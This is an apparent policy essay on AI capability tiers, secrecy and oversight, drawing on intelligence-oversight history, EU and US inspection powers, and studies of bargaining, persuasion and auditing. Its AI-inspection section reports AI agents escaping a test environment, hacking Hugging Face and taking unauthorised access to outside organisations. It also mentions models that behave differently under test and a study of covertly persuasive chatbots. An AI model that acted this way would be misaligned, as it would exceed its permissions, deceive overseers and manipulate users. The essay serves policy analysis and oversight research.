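Planet Labs, the Californian company that had supplied NPR's pictures of Semnan, restricted access to its images of the region during the American and Israeli war against Iran in 2026. It first delayed their release by 96 hours, then by 14 days. On 4 April it told customers that it would withhold them indefinitely, The American Bazaar (2026) reports. The hold applied to images taken since 9 March, and the company expected it to last until the war ended.

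The government made a request instead of using a licence condition. Planet's email, quoted in The Free Press Journal, said that officials had asked all satellite image providers to withhold pictures "voluntarily". Vantor, the successor to DigitalGlobe and Maxar, told Gohd in *'It probably will start a precedent'* that it had also restricted images of parts of the Middle East, though not because of a specific government request. Journalists trying to replace Planet's pictures therefore faced restrictions at another large American supplier.

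There was a military case for delay. Planet said its earlier 14-day hold was meant to keep adversaries from using the images to attack the United States and its allies, and a recent photograph can show where aircraft are parked. That reason weakens as an image ages, because a picture several months old would seldom help anyone aim a missile. It could still show the damage from an earlier strike.

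On 28 February, during the war, a missile struck a girls' school in Minab, Iran, killing about 175 people. Numerous news organisations reported that a US military investigation later found the United States responsible, according to GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026). That strike came before the 9 March cut-off. Investigators who relied on Planet would have lost a way to check official accounts of later strikes, and the government that asked for the hold was fighting the war they were investigating.

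### The deliberate error in GPS

The Global Positioning System (GPS) is a rare case of a government deliberately giving the public a worse version of its own technology and later reversing that decision. GPS satellites broadcast signals that a receiver uses to calculate its position. Through a feature called *Selective Availability*, the US military added errors to the civilian signal while authorised users kept the accurate one. On 1 May 2000, President Clinton announced in *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals* (2000) that the errors would end at midnight, which would make civilian positions up to ten times more accurate without new equipment. StrategyPage, in *Electronic Weapons* (2000), expected typical receivers to be accurate to within 10 to 30 metres.

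By then, civilians could already remove most of the deliberate error with *differential correction*. A station at a precisely known location compares its true position with the one it calculates from the satellite signals, and broadcasts the difference. Nearby receivers use the same satellites, so they have almost the same error and can subtract it. More expensive receivers could also combine GPS with GLONASS, its Russian equivalent.

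The government gave other reasons for the change. More than 4 million people used GPS, and the White House expected the market for its applications to grow from $8 billion to over $16 billion in three years. The military had also shown that it could degrade the signal in one region at a time, so it no longer had to degrade it for everyone. *Selective Availability*, an official account, adds that the government decided in 2007 to buy future satellites without the feature so that civilian users would not worry about its return.

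The military gave up the GPS restriction, which had become costly and easy to evade, only once it had a narrower replacement. If officials applied that reasoning to AI, they would restrict particular skills or users and leave the general model on sale, much as Anthropic did with Fable and Mythos. GPS also shows that a restriction can last for years even when it is easy to evade. A presidential decision in 1996 set the policy of ending this one, but Clinton did not carry it out until 2000.

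### When weaker instruments are enough

Critics challenged the US government most successfully on Soviet testing because a large explosion shakes the ground around the world, and no government can keep that signal secret. Better analysis can also reveal more in an old recording. In September 1979, a Norwegian seismic array recorded an earthquake that hid a half-kiloton Soviet test in the usual frequency range. The test stood out clearly when analysts looked at higher frequencies.

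But smaller events produce weaker signals. Von Hippel and colleagues write that both Trump administrations accused Russia and China of conducting small nuclear tests, but offered no evidence against Russia and only ambiguous seismic evidence against China. Outsiders can point out that the evidence is weak, but they can't show that no such test took place, so the accusation can remain unresolved indefinitely.

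Visits can settle questions that distant sensors can't. In 1987 Velikhov took an American delegation to a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, which the US government said broke the treaty on missile defence. The visitors saw that its design suited early warning, not controlling a battle. The radar still broke the treaty, which allowed early-warning radars only at a country's edges, and the Soviet foreign minister admitted the violation two years later. In 1989 a group visited a laser site in Kazakhstan that a Pentagon publication had linked to a secret Soviet missile-defence programme, and found only low-powered lasers. Both trips needed Soviet permission and were possible only because Gorbachev's government wanted outsiders to see the sites.

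Having several suppliers protects the public only if one government can't influence all of them. Planet and Vantor are separate companies, but both are American. US licensing did not apply to foreign satellite operators, and under NOAA's rules their products had already helped loosen the limits on American products. Chinese open-weight models have a similar role in AI, though outsiders can learn from them only what models in general can do. To check a claim about a particular unreleased model, outsiders still need access to it or traces of what it has done.

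## How legislatures, courts and regulators oversee better-equipped bodies

Legislative committees, courts and regulators often have a right to see secret evidence, unlike the people who doubted official claims about Soviet tests and Iraqi tubes. The longest record of how they use that right comes from the oversight of American intelligence agencies, which have had better tools than their overseers since the 1940s.

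### The Church Committee

Until the mid-1970s, a few small subcommittees of Congress supervised the CIA and the NSA. They controlled the agencies' budgets and could have asked about almost anything, but they rarely met. Senator Leverett Saltonstall, a member, said in 1956 that there was information he "would rather not have".

This arrangement ended after Seymour Hersh reported in The New York Times in December 1974 that the CIA had spied on Americans at home. A month later the Senate set up a committee under Frank Church, with subpoena powers and about 150 staff. Its final report (1976) listed what the subcommittees had missed. The CIA had opened nearly a quarter of a million letters. In a programme called SHAMROCK, three telegraph companies had given the NSA copies of millions of international telegrams between 1945 and 1975. When the companies moved from paper to magnetic tape in the 1960s,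 the NSA could search the telegrams by computer for names on a watch list, which made the programme more intrusive without any new law.

The Church Committee's staff could demand any document, but they had to know what to ask for. One of them, Britt Snider, recalled in *Unlucky SHAMROCK* that an early clue came from CIA papers that mentioned office space in New York where the NSA copied telegrams. Congress later created permanent intelligence committees and, in 1978, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret to approve surveillance inside the United States.

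### The secret reading of Section 215

Section 215 of the Patriot Act let the FBI ask the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court to order companies to hand over business records relevant to a terrorism investigation. In May 2006, the court secretly agreed that this covered records of nearly all calls by customers of large telephone companies. The NSA received the numbers, times and durations of the calls, but not their content.

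Official overseers had access to information about this programme. The intelligence committees received briefings, and before Congress renewed the law in 2010 and 2011, the Justice Department prepared a classified summary for all members to read in a secure room. In 2011 the House committee did not forward the invitation to read it to other House members. Senator Ron Wyden, who knew the facts and objected, could only warn the public that it would be "stunned" to learn how the government interpreted the law.

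The judges of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court saw every application, but they relied on the NSA to tell them whether it was obeying their orders. The agency was supposed to search the phone records only for numbers that met a standard of reasonable suspicion. For more than two years, it also checked new records each day against an alert list. In January 2009, 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on that list (11%) met the standard. The NSA explained that nobody there had a complete technical understanding of the system. Reggie Walton, the court's presiding judge, later told The Washington Post that the court lacked the capacity to investigate such violations itself.

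Edward Snowden's leak exposed the NSA's telephone records programme in June 2013. Telephone customers could then sue because they could prove that the NSA had their records. In 2015 an appeals court ruled that Section 215 had never authorised the collection, and Congress ended it. Meanwhile, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, whose members could read the classified files, found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation.

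### The Senate's computers at the CIA

The CIA began harsh interrogations of terrorism suspects in 2002, but for four years it briefed only the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee. The other members learned of the programme in September 2006, hours before President Bush announced it. In 2007 The New York Times reported that the CIA had destroyed videotapes of interrogations. The committee obtained cables describing the taped sessions, found that the treatment was much harsher than the CIA had said, and began a full study in 2009.

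The CIA let Senate staff read its records only in a building it had leased in Virginia, on a computer network it ran. Its contractors read every document before the staff could. In a speech in March 2014, Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that the agency had delivered more than six million pages without an index, and had removed about 920 documents in 2010 after the staff had gained access to them.

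The staff had also found drafts of an internal CIA review that supported some of the findings the agency officially disputed. CIA officials suspected that the staff had obtained the drafts improperly, so they searched the committee's part of the network. The agency's inspector general found that five CIA employees had improperly accessed it. A review board appointed by the CIA's director recommended no punishment.

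In its December 2014 summary, the committee counted 119 detainees, at least 26 of them wrongly held, and said the CIA had repeatedly misstated how well its methods worked. The CIA and the committee's Republicans rejected much of this. Committee staff had not interviewed CIA officers, partly because of a criminal investigation, but they used the agency's own cables to reconstruct what officers had written down. They could not reconstruct what the destroyed tapes had shown. In 2015 Congress limited interrogators to the methods in the Army's public manual.

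### Why neither overseers nor leaks are enough

The legal scholar David Pozen distinguishes two kinds of secret in *Deep Secrecy* (2010). People know that a *shallow* secret exists but not what it contains, while officials hide even the existence of a *deep* one. Most secrets fall somewhere between, and Pozen places them by how many people know they exist, who those people are, how much they know and how soon they find out. SHAMROCK was deep for almost everyone. The reading of Section 215 was shallow for the intelligence committees and deep for most voters, who could look up the statute but did not know it had a second meaning.

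Subpoenas, lawsuits and questions at hearings can uncover a secret only if someone suspects it exists. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, it became a shallow secret, one that outsiders know exists. For the six weeks before that, only the company's staff and perhaps a few others knew of it, so it was much closer to a deep secret, one that outsiders don't suspect.

Rahul Sagar, a political theorist, asks in *Secrets and Leaks* (2013) who can make sure that officials use secrecy properly. Judges usually lack the expertise to second-guess an agency, and they hear mainly what it tells them. Legislators with secret access may do better, but the public can't see whether they do, so it has to trust the legislators as well as the officials. Readers of the Senate's 1978 summary on DES had to trust the Senate in this way, even though the summary was largely right.

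Leaks get round this problem, but an anonymous official may have partisan motives or know only some of the facts, and is accountable to nobody. Sagar concludes that democracies cannot do without leaks, but a leaker should have clear evidence of wrongdoing, avoid disproportionate harm, disclose no more than necessary and preferably come forward by name. Snowden gave his name, but he took far more than the evidence on Section 215.

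In these three cases, reporters used leaks to reveal that there was something to investigate. Investigators then used their legal powers to establish the details, which no newspaper could have done from a few documents.

### Powers to inspect AI models

The European Union has the strongest published powers over AI developers. Article 91 of its AI Act lets the AI Office, part of the European Commission, require documents and other information from them. Article 92 lets the office evaluate a model if that information is insufficient or a scientific panel warns of a systemic risk. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the office can appoint independent experts and demand access through the developer's interface or by other means, including source code. MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* reports that draft procedural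 rules would also cover model weights and the computers that run the model. By contrast, the American surveillance court had no investigators of its own and no way to examine the NSA's system.

The Commission could enforce these powers from 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The first test came within weeks, after an OpenAI agent escaped a test environment and hacked the platform Hugging Face that summer, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The companies voluntarily disclosed some documents, but Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that the AI Office judged these insufficient and formally requested information, including about security and external evaluation.

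Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents. Its duties for general-purpose models largely depend on a developer placing the model on the EU market, but the OpenAI agents were running in the company's own evaluations. On a narrow reading, the AI Office would have no right to inspect a stronger model that a company uses only internally, even though it could inspect every model on the EU market.

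US federal oversight depends more on the companies' consent. Under the June 2026 executive order, developers choose whether to submit a model for review, and the public can't see the threshold or the results. Tucker (2026), in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, describes a process that could influence how companies build advanced AI, though many of its details remain confidential.

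Confidentiality affects Congress too. Five Democratic senators had to ask the administration for its "current policy and approach" on limiting access to advanced models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models*. One of them, Mark Warner, is vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee. If the policy was unclear to him, most other legislators probably knew less.

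California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers models that the public can't use. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

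SB 53 makes internal use less of a deep secret, but only for one state office. That office receives the company's summary of its own assessment, and the law gives the office no power to test the model. The public can't request the summaries under California's open-records law. The reports are also three months apart, so Mythos Preview's six weeks of purely internal use could have fallen between two of them. Penalties are small as well. A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue would risk at most $1 million per violation in California, compared with up to $1.5 billion in Europe.

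SB 53 also protects employees who work on critical safety risks from retaliation when they report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or a responsible person inside the company. This addresses part of Sagar's worry, because somebody accountable receives the disclosure and can check it. The law does not protect an employee who goes to the press, as sources did in all three intelligence cases.

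### Governments have tiers too

A government can include some of the best-equipped AI users and some of the worst-equipped. *The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob, Forethought, 2025) reports that private-sector job listings were four times as likely as public-sector ones to be related to AI, and that the Defense Department accounted for 70–90% of federal AI contracts. Vaintrob warns that the parts of government that use AI well could take on more and more work, shifting the balance between institutions even if nobody intended it.

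Adoption has since grown, though unevenly. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted more than 3,600 reported uses at 41 federal agencies in 2025, 69% more than the year before. Five large agencies accounted for over half of them, while the 11 small agencies that reported any had 60 in total. The agencies count their own uses, so the totals show little about how much work the AI does. More than 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation lacked some of the risk information that the White House budget office requires. Gallup found that government workers have rapidly taken up AI in the past two years, although they still trail the leading private industries.

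These figures mostly concern ordinary AI tools, and agencies' access to Mythos differed far more sharply. In April 2026 the NSA was using Mythos Preview while CISA, the agency that helps defend civilian government networks, had no access, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). In June officials responsible for other agencies' computers complained that the White House cyber office had told them nothing about how to get or use the model. Defense One's *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* (2026) quotes one person who described many of them as "arbitrarily blocked".

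CISA obtained the model at about that time, two months after its announcement, but still lacked clear guidance (DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*). Two weeks later, even some NSA units could no longer use the newer model, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*.

President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and a judge later found the government's actions against the company "arbitrary and capricious". The judge did not need a strong AI model to decide this, because the question was whether officials had acted lawfully and given adequate reasons. Courts can check many decisions about AI access in the same way, provided that the reasons are on record.

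Congress largely uses commercial AI products available to the public rather than restricted models. According to FedScoop, the Senate approved Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT, and offered each employee one free licence for either Gemini or ChatGPT. The Spokesman-Review's *ChatGPT, other chatbots approved for official use in the Senate* reports that House staff can also use Claude. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026) reports that lawmakers and their staff use chatbots to draft amendments and prepare questions for hearings, so a committee could use OpenAI's model to prepare questions for the company's executives.

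The EU's cybersecurity agency also had to wait for Mythos 5. It was testing the model by 10 September, three months after the release, and only after Brussels had negotiated for access, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). The wait shows that a public body with wide responsibilities can lack a tool that selected companies already have. It does not show that Article 92 of the AI Act failed, because the agency needed the model for defence rather than for enforcing the Act.

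### Equal access for legislatures and courts

One remedy is to give legislatures and courts the same models as the bodies they oversee. This could have helped the Senate's CIA inquiry, which involved six million pages. At two minutes a page, one person would need about 100 years of full-time work to read them. An AI model could read them all and flag contradictions for staff to check. Last year's public model might do this nearly as well as the newest restricted one, so a committee needs a secure system and trained staff more than it needs the NSA's model.

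To test a claim about a particular model, however, such as how often Mythos raises false alarms, a committee needs the model or an expert who can use it. For a court, a technical adviser with access would usually be more useful than a licence for every judge. In 2015, Congress similarly told the surveillance court to appoint outside advisers for important new questions. One anonymous source in Defense One's article on federal agencies and Mythos likewise cautioned that access alone is "not some magical silver bullet".

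The company that runs the system must also be unable to watch the investigation. If a committee used Anthropic's own system to investigate the company, under the data-retention terms of its cyber programme, the committee would reveal to Anthropic what it was looking for, as Senate staff did to the CIA by working on the agency's network. The legislature would need to run the system on computers it controls, or have a contract that stops the developer from reading its queries.

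Equal access would not have exposed SHAMROCK, because nobody was looking for it. It may also not be enough to oversee the AI systems themselves. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) argues that disclosure works best when a system is simple enough for an overseer to understand. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a criminal risk score although the court could not examine the company's secret method. An expert could have checked that method if the company had disclosed it. But recent models can recognise tests and behave differently in them, and access to their weights does not solve this problem. Rost compares only six arrangements, is the only rater, and cannot tell whether advanced AI or weak institutions cause the worse results at the frontier.

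### Publicly owned AI

A government could also build its own models, as Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders proposed in *On the Need for an AI Public Option* (Schneier on Security, 2023). They argue that buying a company's model would not give the public detailed knowledge of how it was trained and how it works. They accept that a public model might be worse, but think wider access would be worth it. In *The National Security Case for Public AI*, Sitaraman and Pascal would add public data centres and permanent technical staff, who could also judge private products better than outside contractors do.

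Cost is a serious obstacle to staying near the frontier. Schneier and Sanders put the cost of one competitive training run at more than $100 million in 2023. If costs then grew by a factor of two to three and a half each year, as Woodward and Rogoyski estimate, a competitive run would cost roughly $0.8 billion to $4.3 billion by 2026. The Library of Congress, whose researchers advise legislators, asked for $5.4 million for an AI platform, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Must Fund AI to Boost Its Research, Librarian Says* (2026). That might pay for a private installation of an existing open-weight model, but not for developing a rival to Mythos.

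Public ownership also does not guarantee public control. The NSA and the CIA are public agencies, and both withheld information from their overseers. A national AI model run by the executive might strengthen the executive most. The intelligence cases support a more modest version, in which the legislature has its own staff and computers and uses models that others have built. These staff could read records and question experts independently, but they would still need legal powers to examine a company's unreleased models.

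### Secrecy that expires

Under a 2009 executive order, most classified American records of historical value become public automatically after 25 years, unless an agency obtains an exemption. This makes officials justify continued secrecy, rather than making outsiders argue for disclosure. But 25 years is too long to wait to correct a current abuse. The first order for bulk telephone records would have stayed secret until the end of 2031, long after the 2013 leak. The earliest interrogation records would be due for release at the end of 2027.

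Governments could often release information about AI much sooner, because many technical leads last only months. A government could publish its test results and reasons for restricting a model once an open-weight model has similar abilities, much as NOAA loosens satellite limits when foreign suppliers catch up. It would not have to publish the weights or working attack code. Legal interpretations and entry criteria need even less protection. Since 2015, American law has required officials to review the surveillance court's significant opinions for release, with redactions where necessary. The same treatment would suit the secret framework of August 2026.

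A deadline on a document helps little if nobody knows the document exists. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI companies record every consequential decision, including who made it and who objected. A supervisor would read the full record, and the public would see a summary. A company could keep a record's contents secret but never its existence, and it would have to give a reason and a time limit for anything it withheld. In Pozen's terms, this would turn deep secrets into shallow ones. The proposal depends on companies recording their decisions, so the supervisor would need to inspect computer logs as well as the paperwork.

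Legislatures can put time limits on powers as well as on secrecy. Section 215 of the Patriot Act had an end date, so Congress had to vote repeatedly on whether to renew it. Congress did so while most voters did not know the NSA was using it to collect data in bulk, then ended the bulk collection at the first deadline after the program leaked. A time limit on restricted access to AI would likewise make legislators decide whether to renew it, but before voting they would need to know how those with access had used it.

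## Experiments that give people and agents unequal models

A legislature deciding whether to renew restricted access would want to know how much a better AI model helps its user. Researchers have measured this on a small scale in bargaining and persuasion. Most of the bargaining experiments set a stronger model against a weaker one, which is the comparison that matters for capability tiers. The best-known persuasion experiments set AI against people or compare ways of using a chatbot, so they reveal less about what a privileged tier would gain over a public with good models of its own.

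### A marketplace inside Anthropic

In December 2025, Anthropic gave 69 of its employees in San Francisco $100 each to spend on one another's belongings. For Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude briefly interviewed each person about what they wanted to buy and sell. AI agents then did all the advertising and haggling in the company's messaging system, without consulting anyone. In the run that counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, which the employees honored by handing over the goods.

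Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest, instead. The participants did not know how the runs differed.

People with Opus completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. When the same item sold in several runs, an Opus seller got $2.68 more for it than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The median price was only $12. One broken folding bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no statistically significant difference.

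The people with the weaker model did not seem to notice. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants gave Opus's deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time, and the sample is too small to rule out a modest preference for Opus. But participants had seen the results of all four runs, so they had a better chance of spotting a bad deal than a shopper who sees only one price.

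The participants were colleagues trading second-hand goods, whereas professional sellers might bargain harder against a weak agent. The agents also chose their own trades, so part of Opus's advantage may come from finding better opportunities rather than bargaining. And Anthropic, which sells both models, benefits if customers believe the stronger one is worth its price.

### Bargaining in simulations

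In *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), all the traders were AI models. Nine models took turns as buyer and seller of 50 products, including electronics, vehicles and homes. Only the seller knew the wholesale cost. The researchers compared three weak models with a strong one, DeepSeek-R1, on the 39 negotiations that every pairing had completed.

Weak buyers paid 1–2% more against DeepSeek-R1 than DeepSeek-R1 paid when it bargained with itself, and weak sellers got 7–14% less. These are percentages of the sale price, so a seller with a thin margin would lose a much larger share of its profit. The weaker models also broke their instructions more often. Qwen2.5-7B agreed to exceed its user's budget in about 12% of cases, compared with less than 2% for DeepSeek-R1.

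The results probably overstate what a short lead is worth. One of the weak models, GPT-3.5, was roughly two years older than DeepSeek-R1, while the public lagged by only months in 2026. The average price in the comparison was about $1.4 million, so the percentages mostly reflect expensive property sales.

Simulations confirm that the choice of model matters. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), 18 models each ran a business for a simulated year. On a scale where accepting a supplier's first quote scores 0.50, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.811 and the open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 0.596. The choice of model changed the score about four times as much as the type of supplier did. Among the 13 models in *TERMS-Bench* (2026), the choice of model explained two to eight times as much variation as the type of opponent.

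It is less clear that a generally stronger model bargains better. Zhu and colleagues found that larger models in the Qwen family got better deals in both roles. But *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) found no consistent link between size and performance except among Google's Gemini models. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found very uneven results among companies' leading models and concluded that a model's advantage depends on its opponent. A company could therefore have the best model for research or programming without having the best negotiator.

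One side's use of AI can also benefit the other. Zhu and colleagues had agents bargain over a single price, so every dollar one side gained came from the other. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), people negotiated trades that could benefit both sides, with or without AI help. When AI could negotiate on people's behalf, those who didn't use it gained more on average than those who did in the same games. The AI's proposals created more total value, and the other players shared in it. However, this experiment compared having AI help with having none, and the people who declined help may already have been better negotiators.

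### How a 2% disadvantage grows

Suppose two traders start with the same capital. Once a year, each spends all of it on stock, sells the stock and reinvests the proceeds. They sell at the same prices, but the trader with the weaker agent pays 2% more for stock, about the most that weak buyers overpaid in the simulation by Zhu and colleagues. After *n* rounds, the ratio of the better-equipped trader's capital to the other's is

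1.02^*n*.

After one year the better-equipped trader is 2% ahead, and after 20 years 49% ahead. If both turned over their stock every month, the better-equipped trader would have about 116 times as much as the other after 20 years (1.02^240). That is not a realistic forecast, because it assumes that nothing interferes for two decades.

Competition would be the first thing to limit a stronger agent's advantage. In the simulation, each buyer faced only one seller, but a buyer with five possible suppliers can refuse a bad offer, and even a weak agent can compare five prices. These alternatives help only if the agent uses them, and the models in *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) mostly ignored the strength of their bargaining position. They even tended to concede more when their position was stronger.

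The losing trader could also switch to the better model if both are on sale, as Haiku and Opus are, but a trader in the public tier can't buy a model reserved for the privileged tier. At the end of 2026 this restriction made little difference to ordinary commerce, because Fable had nearly the same general ability as Mythos. It would matter much more if companies stopped selling their best general models.

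People look for a better agent only if they know they are losing, and a shopper who overpays 2% on a $20 purchase may not notice the 40-cent loss. A consumer group could detect such losses by sending different agents to buy the same goods. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) lists two other proposed remedies: basic agent services for everyone, and credentials that let agents deal only with others of similar ability. The credentials would help only if the stronger side accepted them, and a company that profits from a better model has little reason to do so.

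### AI against human persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a partner for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether the partner was a person or an AI model.

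The AI models moved opinion 4.6 points further than 56 elite debaters did, four of them world champions, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did. In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by 21.3 pence, more than three times the 6.6 pence increase from professional canvassers.

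The AI's lead seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the models to roughly the debaters' speed and length, the lead over debaters who had trained against the AI disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how far opinion moved, even though some were false. *Just the Facts* (2026) also suggests that content matters. An AI that offered facts and counterarguments without being told to persuade reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 11.6 points, while one told to persuade without evidence reduced it by 3.8.

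A large lead over human debaters is poor evidence that the newest model would have a large lead over an older one, because last year's public models can also write long replies quickly.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared four models with one another in tests on 12,988 Americans in August 2025. On whether immigrants without legal status should qualify for cheaper in-state college tuition, the most persuasive model, Claude Sonnet 4, raised support by 22.4 percentage points. The least persuasive, Grok 4, raised it by 18.8 points, and a human campaign video raised it by 13.5. The 3.6-point gap between the two models was smaller than the 5.3-point gap between Grok 4 and the video.

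Instructions mattered about as much as the choice of model. Across the two issues in the experiment, telling GPT-4.1 to rely on information cut its effect from 17.1 points to 12.7. A campaign with a restricted model might therefore lose its advantage to an opponent who uses a public one well. However, the experiment tested only four models, all publicly available.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

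In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla studied ongoing chatbot use rather than a single paid conversation. They divided 3,160 people into three groups. One used a chatbot that covertly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

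The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations over eight weeks, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no version of the question, these shifts equal 1 and 21 percentage points. The result is compatible with the large effects that Hackenburg and colleagues found, because both experiments show that AI can persuade people who sit through an argument. But a chatbot can't make its users sit through one, and the covert chatbot could argue only when they raised the subject.

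A developer that secretly biased a popular chatbot might therefore gain much less influence than the conversation experiments suggest. A one-point shift could still exceed the margin in a close election, but only if nearly all voters used the same chatbot, the shift carried over to their votes and nobody countered it. The experiment covered one policy for two months, so it can't show the effects of years of use.

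Most of the effect of an open conversation also wears off. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36–42% of it remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect on donations was no longer detectable.

Warnings may give some protection against AI persuasion. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a short lesson helped, but Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-written did not make them less persuasive.

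### Why none of this measures political power

These experiments measured prices, opinions and small donations rather than political power, which is the ability to decide what other people must do or to choose who decides it. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) comes closer to measuring it, because it tested political behaviour as well as attitudes and found sizeable effects on both. But according to Hackenburg and colleagues, effects on attitudes and effects on behaviour can be uncorrelated, so a shift in opinion does not reliably predict how many people will act.

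The experiments also leave out most of political competition. Researchers supplied the audience, and usually only one side spoke, whereas a real campaign has to reach busy people and its opponents answer. The losing side in real politics can also organise, go to court or change the rules, which no participant in these experiments could do.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no evidence of AI persuasion working outside studies, even though every campaign and intelligence agency can use persuasive models. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, expects that turning the ability into real influence may be harder. The lack of visible effects is a good reason to doubt that persuasive skill alone brings power. However, a successful covert campaign might go unnoticed, and rivals with similar models might cancel each other out, which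 might change if only one side had the strongest model.

Comparing users with unequal models also leaves out the power of the companies that supply the models. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a developer could influence a contest, even if both sides had the same model, by deciding which positions the model will argue for. The theories of exclusive access are mainly about hacking, strategic planning and the replacement of workers, none of which these experiments tested.

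## What outside auditors can find with less access

A capability tier can hamper outside auditors because a company may show them only part of the model they are examining, and because they may have to work with weaker AI tools than the company's own staff use. Researchers have measured the effect of partial access in controlled tests. Evidence about auditors' tools comes mainly from an investigation in August 2026, in which three people had six days to work out what roughly 1,200 AI agents had done.

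An auditor with *black-box* access sees only a model's answers. One with *white-box* access also sees its parameters or internal computations. The model processes each input in a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers and passes it on. An auditor can find things in those numbers that the final answer doesn't show.

### Three simulated audits

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks called *probes* to do an auditor's job. They varied how much of the audited model a probe could access, how many of the model's responses it was given, and how many parameters the probe itself had, which was their measure of computing power. They trained probes 64 times for every combination and compared the results.

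One audit estimated the *fairness gap*, the difference between the rates at which a model approves two groups. A model that approves 60% of one group and 45% of the other has a gap of 0.15. The researchers trained 1,650 small yes-or-no classifiers with gaps of many sizes, then used other models, called probes, to estimate those gaps. For probes with at least 10,000 parameters, using more of the classifier's responses cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. Making the probe larger cut the error by 0.02 to 0.10, but giving it access to the classifier's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

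This makes sense because the fairness gap is a difference between two averages of the model's answers, so the answers already contain the information. Suppose an auditor simply compares the averages, using *m* queries for each group, and the model approves about half of each. The standard error of the estimate is then

√(0.25/*m* + 0.25/*m*),

which is 0.10 with 50 queries per group and 0.01 with 5,000. An auditor whom a company refuses to show a model's internals can still measure its fairness gap accurately by asking more questions.

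In another audit, the developer sometimes cheated by reporting the model's response to a different case from the one the auditor asked about. The researchers scored probes by the chance that they would rate a random fake response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes given only the yes-or-no answer scored about 0.5, however much data or computing power they had, because a false answer looks the same as a true one unless the auditor already knows how the model behaves.

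More access raised the probe's score. The average rose by 0.08 when the probe was given the raw number behind the answer, by another 0.06 when the last internal layer was added, and by another 0.05 with the first layer, which is closest to the original question. The resulting average was still only about 0.7, though probes with more data did better.

The auditor also needed more access when the developer cheated more carefully. In an early version of the test, the developer swapped in the most similar case that had the opposite answer. Such cases lie close to the model's dividing line between yes and no, so the auditor could detect nearly every fake from the raw number alone. The researchers then made the developer choose substitutes about which the model was equally confident, and the raw number was no longer enough.

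### Exchanging data for access

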